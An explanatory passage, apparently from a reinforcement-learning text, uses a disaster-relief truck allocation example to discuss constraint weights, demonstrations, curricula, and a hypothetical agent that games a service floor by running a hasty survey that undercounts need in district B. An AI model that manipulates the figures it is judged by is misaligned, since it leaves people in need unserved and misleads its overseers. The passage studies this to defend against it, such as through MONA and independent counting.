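The weight λ also adjusts when conditions change. After the landslide, B needs about 53 truck-days to reach a 40% service rate, and the program raises λ to the required value of about 9,333 without anyone retuning the reward. But if the road closes after 20 truck-days, no plan can meet the floor and λ rises without limit. The designers need a fallback for this case, such as getting as close to the floor as possible and using the remaining trucks in A, which would serve 8,800 people.

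Demonstrations matter more if the designers keep the bonus of 3,000 for serving at least 40% of both districts. Last year's planners sent only 20 truck-days to B, so an agent that copied them would miss the bonus and earn less than one that neglected B. Further training would soon undo what it had learned from them. To earn the bonus, the demonstrations have to send at least 40 truck-days to B.

A curriculum could instead start with a threshold of 10%. An agent that sends each truck-day to B with 20% probability reaches 10 truck-days in more than 99% of attempts, but almost never reaches 40. The designers could then raise the threshold in steps small enough that some attempts already meet the next one.

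A floor can still fail if the agent controls the figures used to calculate it. Suppose the agent surveys both districts before allocating the trucks, and a hasty survey records only 400 of the 4,000 people in need in B. A 40% floor on recorded need then requires serving only 160 people there, which takes 4 truck-days. The other 96 truck-days go to A, and the total served rises from 7,600 to 9,760, but only 4% of the people in need in B are served.

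Ordinary reinforcement learning would reinforce the hasty survey. So would counterfactual credit, because replacing the hasty survey with a careful one lowers the final score by 2,160. MONA could prevent this if an overseer judged the survey by how much of the district it covered, before seeing how many people the trucks served. But an overseer who accepted bad roads as a reason for a short survey would still approve the shortcut. The agency could avoid relying on the overseer's judgement by having someone other than the agent count the people in need.
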